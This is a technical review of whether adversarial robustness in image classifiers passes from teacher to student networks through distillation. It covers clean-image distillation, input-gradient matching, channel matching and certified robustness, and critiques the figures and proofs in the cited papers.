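The students trained for 200 epochs without the true labels (α = 1), at a temperature of 30 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on CIFAR-100. Each teacher was either a ResNet18 with 11.2 million weights or a WideResNet with 46.2 million. Most students were MobileNetV2s with 2.3 million weights. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, which is accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

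| Dataset and teacher | Teacher | ResNet18 student | MobileNetV2 student |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary ResNet18 | 94.75% / 0.0% | 94.92% / 0.0% | 93.53% / 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained ResNet18 | 76.54% / 44.46% | 76.13% / 40.13% | 76.86% / 38.21% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained WideResNet | 84.41% / 45.75% | – | 92.49% / 5.46% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES WideResNet | 84.92% / 56.61% | – | 85.6% / 21.69% |
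| CIFAR-100, adversarially trained WideResNet | 59.9% / 28.36% | – | 25.54% / 1.30% |

A ResNet18 student reached 90% of the robust accuracy of its adversarially trained ResNet18 teacher, and a MobileNetV2 student of the same teacher reached 86%. Distilling on clean images doesn't guarantee that a student will match its teacher on images perturbed by a few pixel levels, but these students evidently stayed close to theirs.

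Adversarially training the small network directly still works better than distillation. A MobileNetV2 trained that way reached 80.50% clean and 46.90% robust accuracy, beating the distilled one on both. Distillation took about 5 hours, against 41 for adversarial training on the same graphics card, but it needs a robust teacher that has already been trained. The adversarially trained MobileNetV2 also beat the ResNet18 teacher on both measures with a fifth of its weights, so the teacher that passed on its robustness best was a rather poor network.

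The two WideResNets were more robust than the ResNet18, but their students were much less robust. The student of the adversarially trained WideResNet kept 12% of its teacher's robust accuracy, and the student of the TRADES-trained one kept 38%. The first student was 8 points more accurate on clean images than its teacher, which is odd because it was trained without labels. With 92.49% clean accuracy and very little robustness, it looks more like the students of the ordinary ResNet18.

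On CIFAR-100 the student failed differently. Its clean accuracy was only 25.54%, less than half its teacher's. A network can't be robust on images it gets wrong even without an attack, so the student's 1.30% robust accuracy is weak evidence about inheritance. Giving the true labels a weight of 5% raised clean accuracy to 75.94%, well above the teacher's, but lowered robust accuracy to 0.02%.

Augmenting the clean images made the student more robust. Without data augmentation, the ResNet18's MobileNetV2 student reached 32.05% robust accuracy. Random flips raised this to 35.39%, random crops to 37.31%, and both together to the 38.21% in the table. (Goldblum and colleagues label this experiment as using a WideResNet teacher, but the last figure exactly matches that of the ResNet18's student, so the label is probably a mistake.) Adding images that fooled the teacher gave only 38.33%, perhaps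 because the student's weak points differ from the teacher's. Adversarial distillation, which trains the student on attacks against itself, gave 50.22%.

### A small weight on the true labels

People usually mix the true labels into the distillation loss because this improves accuracy. Goldblum and colleagues varied the mixture for the ResNet18 teacher and the MobileNetV2 student on CIFAR-10.

| Weight on the true labels | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
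|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| 1% | 82.93% | 28.36% |
| 5% | 91.58% | 9.65% |
| 10% | 92.34% | 7.96% |
| 30% | 92.33% | 7.54% |
| 50% | 92.14% | 2.73% |

A weight of 1% cost a quarter of the student's robustness, and 5% cost three quarters. This is much more than the loss as printed would lead one to expect. At a high temperature, the teacher's part of the loss pulls each student logit towards the teacher's with a gradient of about α(S_k − T_k)/N, where N is the number of classes and both sets of logits are measured from their averages. The labels contribute (1 − α)(p_k − y_k), where p is the student's probability and y is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. The two balance when

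$$S_k - T_k \approx \frac{N(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\,(y_k - p_k)$$

With ten classes and α = 0.99, the label can raise the student's logit for the true class at most 0.1 above the teacher's, which seems too little to change clean accuracy by 6 points.

A default setting in the code may explain the difference. Goldblum and colleagues used PyTorch, whose KL function by default averages over the classes as well as the images. If they kept that default, the teacher's part of the loss was ten times weaker than the formula implies, and the largest shift was about 1 at α = 0.99 and 5.3 at α = 0.95. Shifts of that size would matter because robust networks have small logits. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) found that the top two logits of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 were often nearly tied and seldom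 more than 5 apart. The label could then outweigh the teacher's prediction on a large share of the images.

Shao and colleagues weighted the labels and the teacher equally. Their TRADES WideResNet teacher had the same clean accuracy as Goldblum and colleagues' (84.92%), so it was probably the same network. Their MobileNetV2 student had 92.56% clean accuracy and 5.97% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 21.69% robust accuracy for the student trained without labels. It did inherit some robustness at smaller budgets. Its robust accuracy was 42.74% at 1/255 and 12.55% at 4/255, compared with 7.43% and 0.00% for a MobileNetV2 trained without a teacher. On ImageNet, even this small-budget robustness did not transfer.

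Robustness therefore trades off against clean accuracy here, as it does in adversarial training, and a developer who adds labels to recover accuracy will lose most of the robustness. But labels can't be the reason the WideResNets' students did badly, because those students trained without them.

### What the teacher's outputs contain

The most likely explanation is that a teacher can fit its training images so well that its outputs on them nearly match the labels. The student sees only training images, so it would then learn roughly what an ordinary network learns. This would also explain how a student trained without labels could beat its teacher by 8 points on test images.

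Seguin and colleagues found that a student's robustness can depend on how long its teacher was trained. They took one adversarially trained ResNet-18 at different points in its training and distilled each version into a new ResNet-18, using clean CIFAR-10 images without labels. The student's robust accuracy was nearly 40% when the teacher had trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data). It was 0% when the teacher had trained for 200 epochs, although that teacher was still robust itself.

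After epoch 100, when the training schedule cut the learning rate, the gap between the teacher's top two logits on training images grew until it resembled an ordinary network's, while the gap on test images stayed small. Robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on training images but falls on test images, begins at about the same time. The teacher was still robust on new images, but its outputs on the student's training images no longer reflected that robustness.

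The form of the loss matters more with such a teacher. With the teacher from epoch 100, matching the logits directly gave the student about 25 points more robust accuracy than matching the softmax probabilities. Raising the temperature, which should have a similar effect to matching the logits, made little difference with Goldblum and colleagues' ResNet18 teacher, presumably because its outputs were already soft. Their student reached 35.44% at temperature 1 and between 38.2% and 38.7% at every temperature they tried from 10 to 100.

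But softness alone isn't enough. Seguin and colleagues altered the logits of the teacher from epoch 40, then trained students on them. Robust accuracy in the table is measured under the first two attacks in AutoAttack.

| What the student learned to match | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's logits, unaltered | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Top logit kept, the rest shuffled among the other classes | 77.6% | 13.3% |
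| The same, after correcting the teacher's mistakes | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| The robust teacher's values, assigned in an ordinary network's order of classes | 87.9% | 0.0% |

The targets in the last row contain the same numbers as the robust teacher's, so they are equally soft. Only the order of the classes differs, yet the student has no robustness. Robust and ordinary networks often differ in which wrong classes they rank highest for an image, and the student seems to need the robust network's ranking. Keeping the top three logits in place preserved almost 80% of the student's robustness, and keeping the top seven preserved 99%.

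In the third row, Seguin and colleagues corrected the teacher's errors. The teacher had misclassified 19.6% of the training images, and for each of these they swapped the logits of the predicted class and the true class. This removed the student's remaining robustness and raised its clean accuracy by more than 14 points. The student's robustness therefore depended on information in the teacher's mistakes, perhaps because a dog that a robust network classifies as a cat really does have a cat's shape or colouring. True labels in the loss also correct these mistakes, which may be why giving them even a small weight reduces robustness so much.

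A teacher that makes few mistakes on the training images provides little of this information. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) found that stopping the teacher's training early also helps when students train on attacked images, with early-stopped teachers producing the most robust students.

### Teacher size and the number of classes

It is harder to say whether the teacher's size matters. Goldblum and colleagues' WideResNet teachers had four times as many weights as their ResNet18 teacher, but they also differed from it in clean accuracy and, in one case, in training method. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the two WideResNets were the same size and one passed on three times as large a share of its robustness as the other. Size may matter indirectly, since a larger network can fit its training images more completely. Goldblum and colleagues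 don't report how well their teachers fitted the training images, which would be the most useful measurement for testing this.

Small robust teachers can also fail to pass on their robustness. *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching* (2022) distilled two of them into a larger ResNet50 student on clean CIFAR-10 images without labels. The ResNet18 teacher had 51.15% robust accuracy and its student had 2.83%. The VGG11 teacher had 47.67% and its student had 20.89%. As in Goldblum and colleagues' results, the less robust and less accurate teacher produced the more robust student. These are only two teacher-student pairs, and the teachers and students were tested against slightly different attacks.

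The effect of the number of classes on how much robustness students inherit is unknown. Goldblum and colleagues' only CIFAR-100 teacher was an adversarially trained WideResNet, a type of teacher that had already done badly on CIFAR-10. They also used a different temperature, and the student barely learned the task. They suggest that CIFAR-100 is harder because many of its classes look alike. That may be right, but testing it would require distilling an early-stopped ResNet18 on both datasets. Seguin and colleagues trained such a teacher on CIFAR-100 (19.3% robust accuracy) but report no students from it.

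### Results under stronger attacks

All of Goldblum and colleagues' figures for clean-input distillation come from 20-step PGD. They tried stronger attacks, including PGD with 1,000 steps and PGD with 100 random restarts, only on networks trained on attacked images. An adversarially trained MobileNetV2's accuracy fell only from 46.90% to 46.51% under the 1,000-step attack. This is weak evidence that the figures for students trained on clean images would hold up, since more steps don't help an attack when the gradients are misleading.

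This objection casts doubt on the successes but not the failures, because a better attack could only lower a score like 5.46%.

PGD overstated the teacher's robustness too. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (2021) tested a TRADES WideResNet with the same clean and PGD accuracies as Goldblum and colleagues' teacher. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.08%, 3.5 points lower than under PGD.

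The best check on the successes is the first row of Seguin and colleagues' table. Under AutoAttack's first two attacks, their teacher had 41.5% robust accuracy and its student 30.4%, averaged over three runs. One of these attacks uses the loss that ignores the scale of the logits. They also ran the full AutoAttack on a few of their models and got similar results. The student kept 73% of its teacher's robust accuracy, compared with 90% for the same pair of architectures in Goldblum and colleagues' experiment. The stronger attack may explain some of the difference, but Seguin and colleagues also used a different loss and gave each training image one fixed target, averaged over several crops and flips, so their student may have missed some of the benefit of augmentation.

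*Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching* concludes that plain distillation can't transfer robustness. Its students seemed about as robust as Goldblum and colleagues had reported when the attack ran at temperature 1, but their robust accuracy dropped sharply when the attack used the training temperature of 30. The paper attributes the apparent robustness at temperature 1 to vanishing gradients, as in defensive distillation.

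That conclusion goes too far. The paper also trained its teachers at temperature 30, and this is how defensive distillation inflates the logits. Goldblum and colleagues say they trained their teachers by the standard methods, which avoid this by using temperature 1. Their student distilled at temperature 1 also reached 35.44%, with no change of temperature that could have masked its gradients. Even in the more pessimistic experiment, the VGG11's student kept 20.89% under the corrected attack, whereas an ordinary network should keep almost nothing.

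### Students that copy a robust model from outside

Two studies of model theft also test clean-input distillation, because the thief trains a student on a robust model's outputs for unattacked images. The studies reach opposite conclusions.

Li, Xu and colleagues, in *Extracting Robust Models with Uncertain Examples*, copied an adversarially trained ResNet18 using only its top predicted class for each image. The copy's robust accuracy was close to zero under 20-step PGD. Under AutoAttack, the same method's robust accuracy was at most 3.70% in one setting of the paper's main comparison. They take this as confirmation that clean samples can't produce a robust model. But the top class leaves out the ordering of the other classes, which Seguin and colleagues found to be essential, and the attacker had only 5,000 images. The result shows that the teacher's full outputs matter, and it doesn't conflict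 with the successes above.

In *Careful What You Wish For*, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) studied model theft in which the thief can see the teacher's output probabilities. They trained ResNet-34 teachers on CIFAR-10 or SVHN (photographs of house numbers), then trained VGG-16 students on the teachers' probabilities for up to 50,000 shrunken ImageNet images. They report that copies of adversarially trained models were as robust as the originals and more robust than copies of ordinary models.

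This result would be striking, since the student never saw images from the teacher's own dataset, but the test was probably too easy. Khaled and colleagues' explanation describes adversarial examples made against the teacher, which fool the students less often. Attacks transferred from another network are weak evidence of how a student would do against an attack on its own gradients. The teachers may not have been very robust either. On SVHN, the adversarially trained teachers scored 96.33% to 96.54% on clean images, slightly above the ordinary teacher's 96.14%, whereas strong adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy.

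No one seems to have tested clean-input distillation with the much more robust teachers of recent years. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) and *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) both evaluate students of such teachers with AutoAttack, but those students train on attacked images. Repeating the distillation with clean images would take little compute. It would be most informative with several checkpoints of each teacher, because the student's robustness depended heavily on when Seguin and colleagues stopped training the teacher.

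## Matching the teacher's input gradients and features on clean images

When a student learns only from a teacher's outputs, the loss constrains its output at each training image but not how that output changes nearby. Several methods therefore match more than the teacher's outputs, and most of them still train the student without adversarial examples. Shao and colleagues added input-gradient matching after finding that plain distillation passed on no robustness on ImageNet. Their teacher, an adversarially trained ResNet50, kept 59.4% accuracy under 40-step PGD at a budget of 0.003, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A ResNet18 distilled from it kept 1.5%, compared with 2.0% for one trained on labels alone.

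### Adding the gradient to the loss

Their method, knowledge distillation with input gradient alignment (KDIGA), minimises

$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}(y,S(x)) + \lambda_2\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)/\tau\,\|\,S(x)/\tau\big) + \lambda_3\,\big\|\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(y,S(x)) - \nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(y,T(x))\big\|_2$$

where the KL term compares the softmax probabilities at temperature τ. The first two terms fit the labels and the teacher's outputs, as in ordinary distillation. The third is the length of the difference between the two networks' input gradients, which is zero only when both losses respond in the same way to every tiny change. It would penalise a student that agrees with its teacher at a training image but is ten times as steep there.

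Shao and colleagues set λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.5 and the temperature to 1. Training doesn't require attacks, but each step differentiates through the input gradients, which takes more compute than ordinary distillation. The table shows their ImageNet results.

| Network | Clean | PGD, 0.003 | PGD, 0.01 | AutoAttack, 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 (teacher) | 63.1% | 59.4% | 49.0% | 42.5% |
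| ResNet18, labels only | 68.7% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| ResNet18, plain distillation | 66.3% | 1.5% | 0.0% | – |
| ResNet18, gradient matching | 54.2% | 37.5% | 9.2% | 31.9% |
| ResNet50, gradient matching | 58.8% | 42.2% | 12.4% | – |
| ViT-S/16, before distillation | 77.6% | 24.6% | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| ViT-S/16, gradient matching | 77.7% | 50.4% | 11.1% | 32.6% |

The ResNet18 student became far more robust but lost 12 points of clean accuracy compared with plain distillation. The small vision transformer (ViT-S/16) lost no clean accuracy, probably because distillation only fine-tuned its pretrained weights. A ResNet50 student still fell well short of its teacher despite having the same architecture, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the gap.

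The attack budgets are very small. A change of 0.003 is about 0.8/255, less than one step in an ordinary 8-bit image, while the teacher had trained against attacks of 4/255, about five times as large. The largest budget in the table is about 2.6/255, and there the ResNet18 student kept less than a fifth of its teacher's robust accuracy. These results show that robustness to tiny changes can pass through gradients on ImageNet, but they give little evidence about the budgets that defences usually aim for.

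### Students that beat their teachers

Shao and colleagues also report students that are more robust than their teachers. Their main example is a ResNet18 taught by a normally trained transformer, DeiT-S/16. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation size of 0.001, the student's accuracy was 50.0% and the teacher's was 0.4%.

The teacher's 0.4% accuracy under AutoAttack is probably wrong. The paper reports that the same model, DeiT, has 48.9% accuracy under PGD at the same budget of 0.001, and switching to AutoAttack at that budget lowered the other three transformers' accuracy by only 7 to 9 points. The paper also gives two clean accuracies for DeiT, 77.7% in its PGD results and 80.1% in its AutoAttack results.

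The AutoAttack figures for the robust ResNet50 also look odd. At a budget of 0.001, its accuracy is 47.5% under AutoAttack, compared with 61.9% under PGD and 63.1% with no attack. All four of its AutoAttack figures are multiples of 2.5 points, as they would be in a test on 40 images, but the paper reports using 1,000. The PGD results are safer for comparing this teacher with its students.

The claim that students can be more robust than their teachers doesn't depend on DeiT, though. An ordinary ViT-S/16 teacher kept 6.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 0.003, while its ResNet18 student kept 25.0%. Students of two larger transformers were also more than twice as robust as their teachers.

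A student can't inherit robustness that its teacher lacks, so the gradient term must also have another effect. It may make the student smoother. Robust networks have much smaller input gradients than ordinary ones, and matching small gradients requires the student to shrink its own. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) supports this explanation. It reached nearly state-of-the-art robustness on ImageNet without a teacher, by penalising only the size of the network's input gradients on unattacked images. Earlier attempts to do this had given limited robustness.

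Shao and colleagues did not include a student trained with such a penalty but no teacher. Without that control, it is hard to say how much of the 37.5% came from the teacher's particular gradients and how much from smaller gradients of any kind.

### Two plain distillations with different results

On CIFAR-10, Shao and colleagues distilled a WideResNet trained with TRADES into a MobileNetV2. The table gives robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. The last two columns were measured on 1,000 test images. The gradient gap is the length of the difference between the student's and teacher's input gradients, and curvature is how far the student's loss departs from a straight line within 4/255 of an image.

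| Network | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | Gradient gap | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 84.92% | 72.28% | 56.68% | – | – |
| Student, labels only | 91.82% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 4.10 | 12.4 |
| Student, plain distillation | 92.56% | 12.55% | 5.97% | 1.96 | 6.0 |
| Student, gradient matching | 93.03% | 30.16% | 17.81% | 0.59 | 2.6 |
| Student, adversarial distillation | 91.65% | 49.49% | 20.73% | 0.57 | 1.3 |

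In Shao and colleagues' experiments, gradient matching tripled the robust accuracy of plain distillation at 8/255 and slightly raised clean accuracy. But Goldblum and colleagues got 21.69% robust accuracy from plain distillation, with the same student architecture and a teacher that was almost certainly the same network. Both groups trained for 200 epochs, cut the learning rate at the same points and tested with 20-step PGD. The settings that clearly differ are the weight on the true labels (50% for Shao, zero for Goldblum) and the temperature (1 for Shao, 30 for Goldblum).

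The labels are the more likely cause. In Goldblum's tests with a robust ResNet18 teacher, a 50% label weight removed nearly all of the student's robustness, while lowering the temperature to 1 reduced it only slightly. The clean accuracies also suggest that the labels mattered. The student trained without labels scored 85.6%, close to its teacher, while the one trained with them scored 92.56%, close to an ordinary MobileNetV2.

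Another reason a 50% weight does so much damage is that it corrects every mistake the teacher makes on the training images, and Seguin and colleagues found that a student's robustness depended partly on those mistakes. At temperature 1, the student's target is the average of the label and the teacher's probabilities, so the true class always gets at least half of the target. If the teacher gives a picture of a dog 30% for "dog" and 60% for "cat", the student's target is 65% for "dog" and 30% for "cat".

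Temperature may still matter more for this teacher than it did for the ResNet18. With a teacher that closely fitted its training images, Seguin and colleagues found that the student did about 25 points worse when it matched probabilities instead of logits. Distilling the TRADES network at temperature 1 without labels would separate the two causes, but neither group reports that experiment.

The weak baseline makes gradient matching look better than it might otherwise. The baseline's robust accuracy of 17.81% is below the 21.69% that plain distillation reached without labels, although its clean accuracy is more than 7 points higher. Shao and colleagues knew that training on labels makes a student less robust. They found that adversarial distillation also gave more robustness without labels, but they kept the 50% weight on labels because clean accuracy fell a lot otherwise. So gradient matching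 may be best seen as a way to recover some robustness in a student that also has to be accurate on clean images.

### What the two propositions prove

The first of Shao and colleagues' propositions states that if the teacher's answers don't change within a given budget, a "perfect student" (one with zero loss on every training example) trained with the gradient term is at least as robust. The proof also assumes that both networks are exactly linear within the budget. The argument is then one line:

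$$S(x+\delta) = S(x) + \delta^\top \nabla S(x) = T(x) + \delta^\top \nabla T(x) = T(x+\delta)$$

These assumptions come close to assuming the result. Two linear functions with the same value and slope at a point are the same function, so if the student matches the teacher on both and both networks are linear around that point, the student must be as robust as the teacher there. The conclusion also covers only the training images, because that is where the loss is zero.

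The proof also has a more technical problem. A loss of zero requires a cross-entropy of zero, so the student must give the true class a probability of 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then zero whatever the slopes of the logits are, so matching it does not constrain those slopes. The proof avoids this by separately assuming that the probabilities differ from the label, which contradicts a loss of zero.

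Dropping the requirement of a zero cross-entropy doesn't fully fix it. The gradient term compares only one weighted sum of the logits' slopes, with weights given by how far each probability is from the label, and many sets of slopes can give the same sum. Suppose a teacher and a student both give the true class a probability of 80% and each of two rivals 10%. The true class's logit then exceeds each rival's by ln 8, or about 2.08. Suppose also that the input is a single value and the slopes are as follows.

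| Rate at which the true class's lead falls | Over the first rival | Over the second rival | Loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1 | 1 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2 |
| Student | 6 | −4 | 0.1 × 6 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.2 |

The outputs and loss gradients match exactly, and both networks are linear. No change smaller than 2.08 alters the teacher's answer, but a change of 2.08/6, or about 0.35, can alter the student's. This can't happen with only two classes, because there is only one difference between logits to match. Matching the input gradient of every logit would prevent it for any number of classes, but would take roughly as many gradient calculations as there are classes.

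The second proposition makes no such assumptions. Write L for a network's cross-entropy loss at a point, and define its curvature γ as the largest gap, anywhere within the budget ε, between the loss and its straight-line approximation at x. Then, for every allowed change δ,

$$|L_S(x+\delta) - L_T(x+\delta)| \le \gamma_S + \gamma_T + L_S(x) + L_T(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla L_S(x) - \nabla L_T(x)\|$$

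The proof replaces each loss at x + δ with its linear approximation plus an error of at most γ, then compares the two approximations. For the bound to show that a student follows its teacher under attack, the gap between their gradients, both losses on the clean image and the curvature of both networks must all be small.

The bound is too loose to guarantee anything for real students. The curvature of the student trained with gradient matching was 4.9 at 8/255, which alone exceeds the loss of 2.3 that a ten-class network gets by giving every class the same probability. The bound would therefore allow the student to do worse than guessing. The paper also measures the gradient gap by its Euclidean length. When the perturbation is limited per pixel, the correct measure is the sum of the absolute differences, which can be up to 55 times as large on CIFAR-10.

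The measurements are still useful for comparing students. Gradient matching and adversarial distillation left nearly the same gradient gap, 0.59 and 0.57, but robust accuracy at 4/255 was 30% and 49%, and the curvature differed by a factor of two. Gradient matching on clean images seems to miss how the gradient changes between the clean image and the attacked one.

Plain distillation also halved the gradient gap, from 4.10 to 1.96, although its loss has no gradient term. Some of that drop may come from the student's gradients aligning with the teacher's, which is the kind of inheritance that matters for transferred attacks. But the gap also shrinks if the student's gradients only get shorter, and the paper doesn't report the angle between the student's and teacher's gradients.

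### Gradients from a teacher trained on other images

In *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, Chan, Tay and Ong (2019) matched input gradients before Shao's group did, using teachers that had first learned a different task. They took a network adversarially trained on one dataset, froze all but its last layer, and refitted that layer to the new dataset using clean images. They then trained a student, which could have a different architecture, on the same images to fit the labels and match the refitted teacher's input gradients.

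The student's loss has two gradient terms. One is the squared difference between the two gradients for the same image. The other uses a discriminator, a small extra network that learns to tell the teacher's gradients from the student's. With J_T and J_S for the gradients and D for the discriminator's estimate that a gradient came from the teacher, the term is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(J_T)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1-D(J_S)\big)\big]$$

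The discriminator is trained to raise this value and the student to lower it. The student can therefore improve by producing gradients that look broadly like the teacher's, even when they differ pixel by pixel. A robust network's gradients look distinctive because they trace the edges of the object in the image, while an ordinary network's resemble noise.

Most of the student's robustness came from the discriminator. On CIFAR-100, with a robust CIFAR-10 teacher, the student's accuracy under 20-step PGD was 21.7% with both terms, 16.0% without the squared difference and 3.9% without the discriminator. Adversarial training reached 23.5% but took 815 seconds per epoch, compared with 347 for the matching method.

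The next table shows their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where every student was a large WideResNet.

| Network | Clean | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 87.25% | 55.5% | 45.9% | 45.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet teacher, refitted | 77.2% | 33.9% | 24.9% | 22.5% |
| Student, images enlarged by interpolation | 88.7% | 52.5% | 45.1% | 43.0% |
| Student, images enlarged by a learned filter | 93.2% | 58.8% | 32.4% | 18.7% |
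| MNIST teacher, refitted | 33.4% | 0.44% | 0.12% | – |
| Student of the MNIST teacher | 93.6% | 63.6% | 43.5% | – |

The student in the third row came within about two points of adversarial training and was almost twice as robust as its teacher. Its accuracy barely fell after 20 PGD steps, so the result probably holds against stronger versions of the attack.

The robustness of the MNIST teacher's student is more doubtful. Its accuracy fell by 20 points between 5 and 20 attack steps, and the paper doesn't give figures for 50 or 100 steps. The learned-filter student's accuracy followed a similar pattern at first and ended at 18.7%. Chan and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, which wasn't available in 2019, so none of these students has been tested against a gradient-free attack.

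It is also hard to call this inheritance, because the MNIST teacher misclassified two thirds of the CIFAR-10 images and had almost no robustness on the rest. The student may have gained from smoother, less noisy gradients, as Shao's ResNet18 students may have done with ordinary transformers.

Chan and colleagues prove that the discriminator term reaches its minimum when the student's and teacher's gradients are equal. They combine this with an earlier result that a network's robustness has an upper limit, which rises as its gradient lines up better with the image. Matching the teacher's gradient therefore gives the student a similar upper limit, but a high upper limit doesn't guarantee that the student is robust.

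### Matching channels on mixed images

A student can also copy the teacher's internal features. *MixACM* (Awais, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) matched how strongly each channel of a convolutional network responds. A channel is the output of one filter as it scans the image. Earlier work had found that adversarial examples often activate channels that ordinary images rarely activate, and that adversarial training makes the two activation patterns more alike.

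For each block of layers, their method takes the largest value in every channel and collects these into a list a, which they call an activated channel map. It then scales the list to length 1 and compares the teacher's with the student's:

$$\left\|\frac{a_T}{\|a_T\|_2} - \frac{a_S}{\|a_S\|_2}\right\|_2^2$$

If a block has two channels whose largest values are 3 and 4 in the teacher and 6 and 8 in the student, both lists normalize to (0.6, 0.8) and the loss is zero. The student has to copy which channels respond most, but not the scale of the responses or where in the image they occur.

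The student trains on mixup data, which blends pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportions. It also matches the teacher's outputs at temperature 10. The method needs only the gradients used in ordinary training.

On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-34-10 student reached 90.76% clean accuracy and 53.93% under AutoAttack at 8/255, averaged over five runs. A network of the same size trained with TRADES reached 84.92% and 53.08%. The best adversarially trained network of that size in the comparison was more robust, at 56.17%, but less accurate on clean images, at 85.36%. The table shows what each part of the loss contributed, measured with 100-step PGD.

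| Parts of the loss, besides the labels | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's outputs only | 89.38% | 0.21% |
| Channel maps only | 92.87% | 48.38% |
| Channel maps and outputs | 91.17% | 49.53% |
| Channel maps and mixed images | 92.50% | 52.29% |
| All three | 90.76% | 56.65% |

Matching channel maps accounts for most of the robustness. It also conflicts much less with training on the true labels than matching the teacher's outputs does. Goldblum's students matched outputs alone, and even a small label weight removed most of their robustness, but the student here fits the labels better than a TRADES network and stays robust. One possible reason is that labels conflict with the teacher's outputs wherever the teacher is wrong or unsure, but a student can use the same features as its teacher and still predict the correct label.

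Gradient masking also doesn't seem to have inflated these figures. A smaller student kept 47.5% accuracy under PGD with 500 steps, 43.6% under AutoAttack, and 60.2% under Square Attack. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it should be the weakest of the three when gradients are informative.

On ImageNet, the method roughly equalled fast versions of adversarial training. A ResNet-50 student had 59.64% clean accuracy and 31.39% accuracy under 100-step PGD at 4/255, and random augmentation raised these to 62.05% and 33.63%. "Free" training, one of these fast methods, had 60.21% and 31.82%. This is a much better test than Shao's, whose largest perturbation budget was 2.6/255.

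The middle blocks mattered most for robustness. Matching them alone gave 39.37%, compared with 17.24% for the early blocks, 33.13% for the last and 0.31% for the first layer. Matching raw features worked about as well as matching channel maps when teacher and student were similar (56.12% against 56.65%), but worse when the student was shallower and narrower (41.90% against 47.18%).

Small students inherited little. The teacher in the table below was a WideResNet-28-10, where 28 is the depth and 10 the width.

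| Student | Size relative to teacher | Robust, channel matching | Robust, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-5 | 25% | 48.75% | 47.74% |
| WideResNet-16-5 | 12% | 36.95% | 48.11% |
| WideResNet-10-10 | 20% | 6.54% | 44.41% |
| WideResNet-28-1 | 1% | 8.67% | 48.27% |
| WideResNet-10-1 | 0.2% | 1.15% | 38.85% |

All of these networks can learn to be robust, as the last column shows, but the method fails to pass the teacher's robustness on to them. For narrow students, the cause could be the pooling step that reduces the teacher's channels to match the student's. Pooling can't explain the failure of the WideResNet-10-10, which is as wide as its teacher but much shallower. This is a serious limit because people usually distil to get a small network.

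Awais and colleagues also give two theorems. The first limits a student's error under attack, on new images, to roughly

$$2\,\tilde{L}(S) + \frac{8}{\gamma}\,\tilde{L}_{\mathrm{dis}}(S,T) + \text{terms for network complexity and sample size}$$

Here L̃ is the student's loss on attacked training images, L̃_dis is the largest gap between student and teacher that an attacker can produce near each training image (using the teacher's features with the best possible last layer), and γ is a temperature. Both main terms involve attacks, which the method is meant to avoid, so the second theorem bounds them from above by the losses on mixed images. Reducing the losses on mixed images therefore also limits the losses on attacked ones.

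The second theorem covers only two-class problems with the logistic loss, where teacher and student are fully connected networks with the same structure, and it requires further assumptions. It also concerns the networks' outputs, whereas the method gets nearly all its robustness from channel maps. Even without mixed images, the student kept 47.38% accuracy under AutoAttack. The theorem may help explain why mixing adds 6.5 points, but it doesn't explain why robustness transfers.

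### Passing on a certificate

All the robust accuracies so far were measured against specific attacks, so a better attack could lower them. A certificate proves that no attack within a given distance of an input can change the model's prediction. In *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022) asked whether a student can inherit its teacher's certified robustness.

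They used randomized smoothing, which adds random Gaussian noise to an image many times and takes the network's most common answer. If that answer has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up has p_B, no change shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the smoothed answer. Here σ is the size of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and distance is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.32.

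The student trains to match the teacher's probabilities on noisy copies of the training images, with the same noise for both networks. It uses no labels, attacks or input gradients. Vaishnavi and colleagues justify this with a lower bound on the student's probability for the true class, but the bound as they state it guarantees almost nothing. For any image, the student's probability equals the teacher's minus the gap between them. They drop the teacher's probability because it is never negative, so the bound becomes minus the gap, and even a student that matches its teacher perfectly is guaranteed only a probability of at least zero.

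The useful version keeps the dropped term. If the teacher is usually right under noise and the student stays close to the teacher under the same noise, the student is usually right too. Matching outputs is enough here because the certificate depends only on how often the network is right on noisy images, not on its steepest slope, and the student trains on such images. Robustness to a direct attack depends instead on the worst point near each image, which the student may never see.

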